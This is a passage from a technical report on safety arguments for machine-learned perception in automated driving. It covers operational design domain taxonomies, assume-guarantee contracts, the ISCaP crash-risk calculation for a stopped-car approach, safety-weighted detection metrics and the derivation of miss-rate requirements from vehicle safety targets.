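"Good weather" is not a testable limit, so standards bodies have published taxonomies that break an ODD into attributes. An early one was BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), also known as PAS 1883. It has three main branches:

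- Scenery covers things that do not move, such as road types, lane markings, junctions and tunnels.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and, where the system depends on them, radio connections.
- Dynamic elements cover traffic and the speed of the car itself.

Some attributes have suggested thresholds. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres an hour and heavy from 7.6 to 50. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. A developer who names only a general category must handle everything under it, so an ODD that simply allows intersections includes staggered junctions and Y-junctions.

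Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. In an example from a trial at London's Olympic Park, the ODD allows rain up to 10 millimetres an hour. Rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rate at the car can be much higher than the average at the nearest gauge. BSI therefore requires the writer to state the period and area over which the rate is averaged. Visibility describes human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera may affect a radar much less.

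Attributes also interact. A system might be allowed 70 mph on a dry road but only 40 mph in rain, and a checklist of separate attributes cannot easily express this. BSI recommends written rules for such cases.

BSI withdrew the 2020 document on 25 March 2025, after its content had fed into ISO 34503. The replacement, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard. A common vocabulary helps a supplier and a carmaker notice that they mean different things by "rain", but it gives no information about how well a particular detector works in rain.

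### A guarantee with conditions attached

Engineers can write a component's claim as a pair (*A*, *G*), meaning that the component guarantees *G* as long as the assumptions *A* hold. If an assumption fails, the supplier has guaranteed nothing, even if the component works. Salay and colleagues use this form for their top claim. It limits the probability of a crash caused by the detector's errors, assuming that every other part of the driving system operates as designed. A team that expects occasional camera failures can assume a failure rate instead, but must then include those failures in its calculation.

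*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a mathematical version called a perception contract. Let *h*(*x*, *e*) be the output of the perception software when the car is in state *x* and the environment is *e*. The contract *M* assigns to each state a set *M*(*x*) of possible outputs. It must meet two conditions:

1. For every environment in a chosen part *E*′ of all environments, the actual output *h*(*x*, *e*) lies within *M*(*x*).
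2. If the perception output always stays within *M*(*x*), the car stays within a safe set of states, for example between the lane markings.

Together, these conditions allow a proof that the car stays in its lane even though nobody has a full specification of the network. But the proof covers only *E*′, so someone still has to show that a real street, for example one with wet leaves and faded paint, belongs to *E*′.

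The assumptions matter most when a supplier develops perception software without knowing which car will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context and covers it in a clause of its guideline part (ISO, 2012). The element cannot be a complete vehicle function, because it is not developed for a particular vehicle. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) explains that the supplier has to assume the safety concept and system design that a carmaker would normally provide. The supplier develops the element against those assumptions, and the carmaker checks them when integrating it.

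Šljivo and colleagues divide the supplier's guarantees into strong contracts, whose assumptions must hold in every car, and weak contracts, which apply only in some. A detector supplier might require a certain image format everywhere and give separate recall figures for cameras at car and van windscreen height. The supplier attaches evidence to each contract, including the test conditions, so the carmaker can select what applies to its vehicle. Šljivo and colleagues demonstrated the method on software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines, which is much easier to specify than a detector.

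*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies the out-of-context approach to ISO 21448. Its example is a motorway trajectory planner for several car models. The ODD is the German Autobahn at up to 130 km/h, with no pedestrians or cyclists and all vehicles driving forwards. The car has no trailer or roof rack. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner receives a fully accurate map and a complete list of the relevant moving objects around the car, with a reliable prediction of their movements over the next six seconds.

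These simplifications are reasonable in a study of the planner's own weaknesses, but in a product they would leave the safety case incomplete. A detector supplier can offer a miss rate under stated conditions, but it cannot guarantee a complete list of objects. Each supplier could therefore deliver a sound argument for its own element while the planner's argument relies on a more complete list than the detector supplier guarantees. The carmaker has to find this gap and close it, perhaps with additional sensors or a planner that tolerates some missing objects.

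### What engineers say about context

Comparing assumptions in this way works only if people have written them down. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews of about an hour each with 13 people who worked on automated driving. Seven worked for suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four for carmakers from Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. The researchers coded the interviews by theme and then asked four of the interviewees to vote on the results in a focus group.

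None of the 13 was entirely sure what "context definition" meant for automated driving. Two thought it was the same as the ODD, while most regarded the ODD as a representation of the wider context. All accepted the usual definition of an ODD from the engineering association SAE, but most found it incomplete because it left out, for instance, the state of the car's sensors and the behaviour of the driver, who might be drunk or distracted. All complained that there was no standard format.

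The finding most relevant to safety cases is that teams often fail to record assumptions as assumptions. A typical one is that some measured quantity changes linearly, and a developer who takes this for a fact has no reason to test it. Interviewees also reported that the developers who write the driving functions are too little involved in defining the context, and that the people who write requirements often have no direct contact with those who implement them.

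The study is small and draws mainly on one supplier. A theme needed only three of four votes in the focus group, so the results show that these problems exist but not how common they are. ISO 34503 came out a year later and addresses much of the complaint about formats. It does little about undocumented assumptions, which depend on how a company works.

### Why the boundary moves during development

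Heyn and colleagues heard two incompatible accounts of where an ODD comes from. One interviewee's team starts with a use case, explores the conditions in which it takes place and derives the ODD from them. Another interviewee's team starts with a provisional ODD, derives use cases from it and adjusts both until they fit. This team widens the ODD as it learns what the system can do.

The second account seems more realistic for learned components. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that teams mostly use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating domain. For example, a team that wants its car to drive in rain may find in tests that the detector fails above 5 millimetres an hour. It can then improve the detector or add the limit to the ODD. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) goes further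 and derives a readable ODD from the conditions in which a trained detector proved reliable.

A team can legitimately narrow the conditions after seeing test results, as long as it tests the final boundary on new data. If it divides its results into a hundred kinds of situation and keeps the ones with good results, some will have passed by luck. Fine divisions also leave little data for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 test images leave an average of about ten for each. Herd and colleagues had only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Their formula gives a recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the detector's recall for trucks in those conditions is effectively unknown.

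Late discoveries also create a communication problem. Heyn's interviewees said that teams sometimes discover changes to the context only during development, and often have no procedure for checking whether those changes are acceptable. Some teams protect themselves by starting with a very narrow ODD and extending it in small steps, which is safe but slow.

### Noticing that the car has left its ODD

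A limit in the ODD protects people only if the car or its operator notices when conditions cross it. BSI's 2020 specification required the driving system to monitor the ODD attributes while driving. If conditions were about to leave the ODD, the system could hand over to a person, continue in a restricted mode or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a general shift in research from treating the ODD as a fixed description to using it as an input for such decisions.

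Limits on speed and time of day are easy to check, and satellite positioning with a map can usually establish the type of road. Fog, glare, roadworks and crowds are harder because the car has to perceive them. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to recognise elements of the ISO 34503 taxonomy in driving scenes. A safety case that relied on a claim about detecting pedestrians then also relies on a claim about recognising fog. Both claims can fail together, for example if dirt on a shared camera hides the pedestrian and the fog.

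Misidentifying the conditions also distorts the evidence. Herd and colleagues moved some results from clear days into the records for fog at dawn, to imitate a faulty weather classifier. They concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not cause overconfidence. However, their own formula suggests that the errors can cause overconfidence in rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day results end up in the fog record, its 22 cases become about 64. The estimated recall rises from 0.25 to 0.51 and the stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.03, which makes the detector look better and the evidence look stronger than they are.

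A car that drives into a fog bank at 80 km/h needs more than 120 metres to stop comfortably and relies on its detector until it stops. The safety case therefore has to cover the short period after the car leaves the ODD. Most of Heyn's interviewees wanted an explicit description of this outer zone, where performance is worse but still safe. The later discussion of tests and monitors covers how a monitor can recognise unreliable output.

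### What a change invalidates

A carmaker that updates its software every few months cannot write a new safety case each time, so it has to work out which evidence depended on the part that changed.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | All test results for the model, including those on the car's processor | Hazard analysis, requirements, unseen test data |
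| New camera or mounting position | Test data and results, unless the team can show that the images are equivalent | Hazard analysis, braking figures |
| New city | Frequency of each situation; coverage of local signs, roads and road users | Results for situations that both cities share |
| New tracker or planner | Limits on the detector's errors; tests of the whole chain | Results for the detector on single frames |
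| Higher speed or weaker brakes | Hazard analysis, required distances, tests at longer range | Results within the old distance |

Salay and colleagues designed their argument so that it would need little rework when a model is retrained. Its structure depends on the task, such as detecting vehicles, and not on the particular network. After retraining, the team measures the new model's error rates on the existing test sets and recalculates the higher-level figures from them. This saves work, but it assumes that the new model makes the same kinds of error as the old one. Their case study considers only missed vehicles, so a retrained model that found every vehicle but placed some of them in the wrong lane would appear to perform excellently. Reusing a test set also makes it less reliable, because developers who see the results gradually adapt the model to it.

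Šljivo and colleagues give a stricter rule for contracts. If engineers modify a component or the system design, they must reassess all of the component's contracts. If they only add an assumption, for example about timing, they can limit the review to timing contracts. It is hard to narrow the review for a learned component, because retraining it to detect cyclists better can change how it responds to anything else.

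The effect of moving to a new city is easy to underestimate because the software may not need to change. Salay and colleagues note that the frequency of difficult conditions varies with geography. The team can get some of the new frequencies from weather records, and can use sales statistics to find out how common different shapes and colours of car are. Neither source covers an unfamiliar kind of tram or a local habit of crossing between moving cars, so the team also has to collect images in the city.

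After release, data from the road can keep the safety case current. Herd and colleagues propose running the detector in "shadow mode", where its output doesn't affect the car, and recording successes and failures separately for each situation. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather. In a simulation with 5,000 driving cycles and eight situations, the method recovered the failure rates the researchers set. But the simulation assumed certain knowledge of the weather and a correct verdict on every detection, and a car on the road has neither. The car records a missed pedestrian as a failure only if another sensor, a later frame or a person reviewing the data reveals the mistake.

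Each retraining also weakens the field record, because the recorded successes came from the previous model. The team can start counting again or argue that the old results are still some evidence for the new model. For clear days, new evidence arrives quickly enough that the choice hardly matters. For fog at dawn, a company that retrains every month may never collect enough cases for any single version, and it would then have to rely on targeted tests or exclude fog from the ODD.

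## From a vehicle hazard to a limit on perception errors

A carmaker counts crashes per mile or per hour of driving, while a detector team counts misses per image. Salay and colleagues illustrate this with two sample claims from the Adelard templates: the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles on average, and a YOLO detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Even if a team proved both claims, an assessor would not know whether 87% is enough to keep the car within the crash limit. As with missed pedestrians, much depends on whether the other 13% are scattered frames, which a tracker can bridge, or consecutive frames covering a whole approach to a red light.

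Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, proposed that safety requirements should limit a car's uncertainty about each kind of fact in each driving situation. For example, a big pothole matters for safety, while minor roughness in the road matters only for comfort. They did not give a way to calculate the limits. Salay and Czarnecki later developed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) with colleagues at Waterloo and the supplier DENSO to try to provide one. ISCaP is a GSN template that sits between the vehicle's safety case and the detector's own module.

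### Which errors count

Let *T*(*x*) be the correct output for a sensor frame *x*, and *C*(*x*) the detector's actual output. A misperception is any frame where *C*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*). This definition includes a bounding box that is one pixel too wide, so trying to limit all misperceptions would be hopeless.

Salay and colleagues instead describe errors as patterns. A pattern can concern one frame, such as a missed object within 20 metres of the car, or a whole stretch of driving, such as a miss of this kind in at least 30% of the frames.

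They then tie each pattern to a hazardous driving situation, which they call a "hazardous behaviour sensitive scenario". In such a scenario, a particular wrong action by the car would lead to a crash, given how other road users react. For example, the car may be waiting to turn left while an oncoming car is too close to stop. A hazardous misperception pattern combines such a situation with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause the wrong action. In the left turn, the detector might miss the oncoming car in several frames or overestimate its distance. The same errors would be harmless if the car were waiting at a red light.

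### Adding up the risk

ISCaP puts an upper limit on the probability that a randomly chosen state of the drive is a crash caused by misperception. A state is a snapshot of the car and its surroundings, taken at the detector's frame rate. The limit is

risk ≤ residual + Σ (crash rate × misperception rate × exposure),

where the sum runs over all hazardous misperception patterns.

| Term | Meaning | Possible evidence |
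|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | Probability of a crash, given the situation and the misperceptions | Simulated drives with injected errors, or a cautious value of 1 |
| Misperception rate | Probability of the misperceptions, given the situation | Detector tests |
| Exposure | Probability that a state ends such a situation | The vehicle's hazard analysis |
| Residual | Probability of a misperception-caused crash that no listed pattern covers | Evidence that the hazard analysis is complete |

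The product follows from the chain rule of probability. If *S* is the situation and *M* the sequence of misperceptions, then

*P*(crash, *M*, *S*) = *P*(crash | *M*, *S*) × *P*(*M* | *S*) × *P*(*S*).

The products can be added only if the patterns do not overlap, so engineers define a separate pattern for any overlap. They also need evidence that *M* includes every dangerous sequence. If 12 misses can cause a crash but the pattern starts at 14, the calculation leaves out some crashes.

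A carmaker can use the formula to divide an acceptable crash risk into a limit for each pattern, or to calculate the crash risk from test results.

The misperception rate is hard to measure directly because a reasonable detector seldom makes a long series of errors. Salay and colleagues therefore divide each situation by perception conditions, such as rain, low sun or crowding, which affect the detector but not the car's motion:

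*P*(*M* | *S*) = Σ *P*(*M* | *S*, condition) × *P*(condition | *S*).

One condition, called nominal, covers every case the others leave out. For each condition, a "linking expression" converts the error rate in single frames into the probability of the whole sequence. The result depends heavily on this conversion.

### The stopped car, step by step

The case study uses PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on the KITTI data. As in the earlier example, the car travels at up to 40 km/h and begins to brake gently about 35 metres from a stopped vehicle.

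Suppose the detector then misses the stopped vehicle for long enough that it disappears from the planner's list, and the car starts to accelerate. When the vehicle reappears on the list, the car can brake at up to 2.86 m/s². Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the worst interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle and lasts 0.48 seconds. Their figures imply that the car has slowed to 7.9 m/s when the interruption begins. After accelerating at 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left and needs 15.4 metres to stop, so a slightly longer interruption would make a crash unavoidable.

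At ten frames a second, this means 5 frames of lost braking. The tracker drops the vehicle only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 5 + 9 = 14 misses. The pattern is therefore 14 or more missed frames during the approach, consecutive or not. An approach has at most 55 frames, because gentle braking from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 seconds.

If the detector misses the vehicle in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, the probability of the pattern is at most

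Σ C(55, *l*) *p*^*l* (1 − *p*)^(55 − *l*), for *l* from 14 to 55,

where C(55, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* frames out of 55.

To estimate *p*, they tested PointPillars on frames with a car ahead. They treated a scene as crowded if it had more than 10 objects within 40 metres. To allow for sampling error at the 99% confidence level, they added 2.58 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*) to the miss rate *m* measured in *N* frames.

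| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Upper bound on *p* | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues cautiously set the crash rate to 1. They also assume that intersections are 500 metres apart and that each has a stopped car. The approaching car travels 1.11 metres per state, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or 0.0022. Multiplying the three figures gives a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per state.

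At ten states a second, or 36,000 an hour, this limit equals about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. This conversion and the recalculations with other inputs that follow were made for this report. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and one gave as an example of a top-level requirement that the car should not collide "more than once in a billion hours". The case study's limit is about eight million times higher. It is a deliberately pessimistic figure for a research detector without help from other sensors. However, it covers only one kind of collision, while the practitioner's target covers every kind.

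Definition 9, the formula for the per-frame miss rate, contains a misprint. It counts the frames *outside* the dangerous pattern, whereas the tables and accompanying text count those inside it. For nominal scenes, the printed formula would give 0.948 instead of 0.052.

### Misses that come in runs

The result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. At a miss rate of 0.067, the detector misses fewer than four of the 55 frames on average, so 14 independent misses are very unlikely. The result is also sensitive to *p*. Raising *p* from 0.067 to 0.110 makes the pattern about 180 times more likely. Lowering it to 0.022, or one missed frame in 45, would be enough to meet the target of one collision in a billion hours, but it is hard to believe that such a detector is that safe.

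Suppose that one stopped car in a thousand has an unusual shape and the detector misses it in every frame. The average miss rate rises by only 0.001, which a test of 1,479 frames is unlikely to reveal. But the pattern occurs in at least one approach in a thousand, ten times the combined bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. Better detection of ordinary cars would not reduce this figure.

There is good reason to expect such runs. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car in the KITTI data that a lidar-based detector finds for some time, misses for three frames in a row, and then finds again. They suspect that the car's distance and its black paint, which absorbs laser light, caused the misses. A tracker that assumes misses are independent, each with a probability of 0.05, would lower its estimate that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11 after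 those three frames. Motro and Ghosh gave each tracked object an extra property, "detectable" or "not detectable", which tends to persist from one frame to the next. With this change, the estimate is still 0.875 after the three misses, and tracking improved for all three detectors they tried.

Salay and colleagues largely concede the point. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but they expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it, so they want a separate linking expression for such cars. They also distinguish rain, which may disturb each frame separately, from a reflective car body, which stays reflective throughout the approach. ISCaP already allows a different expression for each perception condition, so the template can handle the objection, but correcting the figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ would require data on how long misses last and how common unusual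 cars are.

The calculation is also too pessimistic about scattered misses. The tracker drops a vehicle only after nine misses in a row, and if misses were independent, a run of nine would occur in roughly one nominal approach in a billion. Almost all the sequences counted in the nominal figure are therefore harmless, because the tracker would keep following the vehicle through them, and the figure mostly omits the long runs that would cause a crash.

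*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reuses the stopped-car argument with a YOLO camera detector, but it leaves out the conversion from frames to sequences and treats every missed car in the region ahead as a crash. With a misperception rate of 0.23, the limit is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state, or about 18 crashes an hour. Leaving out the conversion makes the risk look smaller, even though it seems cautious. At a miss rate of 0.23, the binomial formula gives a 38% chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

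### Three misses in 67 frames

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the combined misperception rate in the original case study. Salay and colleagues expected more misses in these scenes, but the measured rate, three misses in 67 frames, was slightly lower than in other scenes. The crowded scenes' contribution is high because the test was small, which made the allowance for sampling error larger than the measured miss rate.

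More test data could therefore reduce the limit without any change to the detector. If 1,479 crowded frames produced the same miss rate, the combined figure would fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a ninth of the published value. This is a strength of ISCaP, since a team can see which missing evidence raises the figure the most.

But the allowance is probably too small. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which Salay and colleagues consider acceptable above 30 frames but which is poor with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper bound of 0.154 instead of 0.110. This raises the probability of 14 or more misses in a crowded approach from 0.002 to 0.036, and the combined misperception rate to about 1.6 × 10⁻³, sixteen times the published figure.

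Even this calculation treats the frames as separate observations. If several of the 67 frames show the same car, they provide less information than 67 separate observations would. The test frames also include moving cars, on the argument that movement does not affect detection in a single frame. That is plausible, but the team would still have to show that the cars covered the same range of distances as in a real approach. The paper leaves the question of representative data to the detector's own module and lists a more systematic treatment of confidence as future work. The general limits of statistical testing also apply.

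### Crashes nobody listed

The case study's final result is "residual + 2.2 × 10⁻⁷". Salay and colleagues do not give the residual a value, so the calculation sets no limit on the total risk from misperception.

They suggest estimating the residual from an NHTSA list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis. They acknowledge that this assumes that data on human drivers apply to automated cars, and that only reported light-vehicle crashes matter. The first assumption seems especially doubtful, because a person rarely brakes hard for a shadow under a bridge, but a detector might report an obstacle there. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, so the team would have to convert it into a probability per state before adding it to the other terms.

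The analysis of the stopped-car situation is also incomplete. It covers only vehicles that the software misses, not those it places in the wrong lane or wrongly reports as moving.

ISCaP also has a single severity level, "crash", so a bump at walking pace counts as much as a fatal collision. The proposed extension runs parallel versions of the argument, one for each severity level, of which ISO 26262 has four. In the left-turn example, a faster oncoming car would make the crash more severe and could reduce the number of misses needed to cause it. The extension is logically simple, but each version needs its own patterns and limits, and an assessor would have to check them all.

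Similarly, the template measures exposure only by how often a situation occurs, which suits situations such as stopping behind a car at an intersection. It does not yet handle prolonged situations, such as following another car for an hour on a motorway.

### The same detector on a motorway

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, a paper from Intel and Mobileye, use a shorter calculation that does suit such situations. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a crash:

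λ = Σ λₚ × *p*ₛ.

The sum covers errors that make a scene look safer than it is and errors that make it look more dangerous. Engineers can divide it further by speed and type of road. The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. ISCaP avoids this assumption by measuring the misperception rate within each situation. The difference would matter in heavy rain, which can lengthen the braking distance and hide the car ahead at the same time.

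Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German motorways have one accident with severe or fatal injuries every 130,000 hours. They also analysed 150 hours of drone recordings of motorway traffic and found that, about 20% of the time, a car was in a situation where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a crash. To keep severe crashes to one in ten million hours, the perception software could therefore make at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ severe misses per hour.

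They also tested PointPillars, the detector from the ISCaP case study, on 1.4 hours of recordings. They found three severe misses totaling 17 frames, or 12.1 missed frames per hour, which the paper misprints as "errors/second". The model predicts a severe crash every 0.4 hours, about 300 times the crash rate in the ISCaP case study.

The roads, speeds and recordings were different, and Oboril and colleagues assumed the worst case, with the vehicle ahead stationary and the car at the speed limit. But much of the difference comes from how the two methods count errors. Oboril and colleagues treat each missed frame as a separate error, whereas ISCaP requires 14 misses before there is any risk. If the three severe misses counted as three errors, the time between crashes would be 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues recognise that, in their model, one miss lasting 500 frames produces the same error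 rate as 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the consequences would be very different. They leave the duration of errors to future work, so both methods still lack information on how long errors last.

### Scores that weigh errors by their consequences

ISCaP needs a separate analysis for each dangerous situation. Other researchers have looked for a single score that reflects the consequences of errors better than average precision does. Such a score can help a team choose between detectors, but it does not by itself produce a limit on crashes per hour.

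Many of these scores use fixed rules about danger. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) considers an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage that a collision could cause. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) criticises that metric for including factors that largely measure the same thing. It instead weights a missed object by its criticality multiplied by its severity. For vehicles, criticality falls from about 1 when a collision is one second away to about 0 at four seconds. The most dangerous miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the next most dangerous four times as much. *EPSM* also combines the result with a score for lane detection, since a missed car in the next lane becomes more dangerous if the software has misplaced the lane boundary. The multipliers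 reflect a judgement about priorities, and different ones could change which detector scores best.

The rules for matching boxes also affect what counts as an error. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes measuring errors at the corners of a box instead of its centre, because planning depends on how much room the vehicle has. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) allows testers to ignore a single missed frame if they can prove that it does not affect driving. In the ISCaP example, the tracker would provide that proof, but only for isolated frames.

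*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) modifies IoU so that the near side of an object counts more than the far side. In a simplified case along one line, a truck occupies the space from 8 to 12 metres ahead. If the detector places it at 7 to 11 metres or at 9 to 13, ordinary IoU is 0.6 either way. With the paper's weighting at its lower tested setting, the nearer box scores 0.66 and the farther one 0.54. The farther box should score lower because it leaves a metre of the truck in space that the planner treats as free.

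This work provides some of the best evidence that safety-weighted scores are useful. In closed-loop simulation, a related score that penalises boxes for failing to cover the near side correlated with the collision rate at 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision. Liao and colleagues also added the weighted IoU to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, and its collision rate on the nuScenes data set fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team that selected models by that score would have rejected the one with the lower collision rate.

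A planner can also be used to measure which errors matter. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a planner on recorded traffic. They run it on the true objects and then on the detected ones, and their metric is the difference between the two predicted distributions of the car's future positions. A perfect detector scores zero. A false detection in a distant car park hardly changes the score, while one directly ahead changes it a lot. When this metric and standard ones gave conflicting results for a scene, people agreed with the planner-based metric 79% of the time. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied it to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. They found that it correlated somewhat with mean average precision but responded differently to dense traffic,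 speed, curves and intersections.

Such a score is valid only for the planner used to compute it, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out. A poor planner may ignore a child on the road, and failing to detect the child would then not count against the detector. A planner update can also change the score even if the detector stays the same.

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Ho (2026) ran detectors at low and high resolution and compared the resulting decisions. In one nuScenes frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the other had missed, but the software misjudged the bus's position and the car braked hard unnecessarily. Across their main tests, 34% to 62% of the resolution changes that affected the decision score made it worse. In 40 of the 79 frames where the change affected both a braking controller and a learned planner, it helped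 one and harmed the other.

Their results also cast doubt on single-frame scores as evidence of safety. When they continued 70 driving situations for eight seconds in simulation, the single-step score had correctly predicted the direction of the effect on safety in only 57% of them. The 95% interval ran from 40% to 73%, so the score may be no better than chance. This is a stricter test than the correlation that Liao and colleagues report, because it concerns individual situations instead of averages for whole models.

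In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the planner to find where missing an object would matter, before a miss occurs. They add an imaginary object at one position after another and check whether the planner's action changes. The software then examines at high resolution only the positions where it does, along with the objects that led to the current action. In about 98% of frames, the planner chose the same action as it did with the full high-resolution image, using about a quarter of the pixels. This agreement rate doesn't measure safety, because the detector can also miss a pedestrian in the full image.

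For a safety case, the same probing might be more useful offline, to search for dangerous misses that engineers have not thought of. It would need to cover sequences as well as single frames, because in the stopped-car example a single miss is not dangerous but 14 can be.

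## Turning safety requirements into model quality requirements

The stopped-car calculation gives a limit on misses over a whole approach, but someone training a network needs a limit that a computer can check on labelled images, such as a maximum miss rate within a given distance. A limit of this kind is a model quality requirement. AMLAS calls for at least one on performance and one on robustness to changes such as rain or sensor noise.

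### Three requirements for a stop sign

Paterson and colleagues derive requirements for their road-sign detector from the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They suggest basing this number on a careful and competent human driver. Dividing it by the number of stop signs along those 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames need a detection. The stopping distance determines how far away detection has to begin. They arrive at three requirements:

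- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none is below 1% per frame.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

No figures are given for the intermediate steps, so a reviewer cannot tell why the first limit is 95% and not 90%. The limit's wording is also ambiguous. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at 30 frames per second. If the 95% applies to each sign, the detector may miss a sign in at most eight of those frames. If it applies to all test frames together, the detector could miss one sign in 20 throughout the approach and still meet the limit, and the car could drive straight through the junction at that sign.

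Paterson and colleagues then translate all three requirements into a single requirement that the mean average precision for stop signs be at least 0.90. With only one class, this is the same as the average precision. They chose this metric because it reflects recall, precision and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, but a detector can reach 0.90 and still break any of the three original requirements.

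Suppose a detector finds 900 of the 1,000 stop signs in a test set and never produces a false box. Its precision is 1.00 at each sign it finds, and the 100 it misses count as zero, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It passes, although its recall is at most 90% at any confidence threshold and so can't reach 95%.

Another detector finds all 1,000 signs with a confidence above 0.6. It also produces 500 false boxes with a confidence of about 0.5 across 10,000 frames without a sign, at most one per frame. Its average precision is 1.00, because every false box ranks below every correct one. But with a confidence threshold of 0.4, it reports a non-existent stop sign in 5% of those frames, five times the limit.

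A predicted box can also pass the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 and still fail the position requirement. Suppose a sign 80 metres away is 15.6 pixels wide in the image, and the predicted box is one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall. The IoU is 0.88, but if the software judges distance by the sign's apparent size, it places the sign about 75 metres away, an error of nearly 5 metres.

Paterson and colleagues propose to justify the figure of 0.90 by showing that an overlap poor enough to violate the average-precision limit also violates the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case instead needs the converse, that any detector violating the 1.2-metre limit also violates the average-precision limit. Otherwise a detector can pass the average-precision test and still misplace signs.

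A team could avoid these problems by keeping the three requirements separate and testing each at the threshold the car will use. This would also follow the advice of Paterson and colleagues, who write that a single value is rarely enough and list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

### From a safety target to a miss rate per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) supplies more of the missing arithmetic, using an aircraft braking system as its example. The system's learned detector looks for no-entry signs at airports and warns the crew. The pilots remain the main protection, so losing a warning counts as a minor failure, with an allowed probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average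 flight.

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and detection begins 85 metres from the sign. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system uses 12 images in this time and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection. These images need not be consecutive.

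The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the system requires. If six of the 12 are enough and misses are independent, the detector can miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the system requires nine, the limit drops to 2.6%. A team that raises the required number to prevent false alarms also needs a better detector. A miss rate per image has no safety meaning unless the required number of detections is also specified. The calculation is too optimistic if misses tend to occur in consecutive images, as they did in the stopped-car example.

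Pai writes that the link between safety objectives and model metrics is often unclear. Aviation has traditionally set numerical failure targets only for hardware and relied on a rigorous development process for software.

### Robustness measured against human vision

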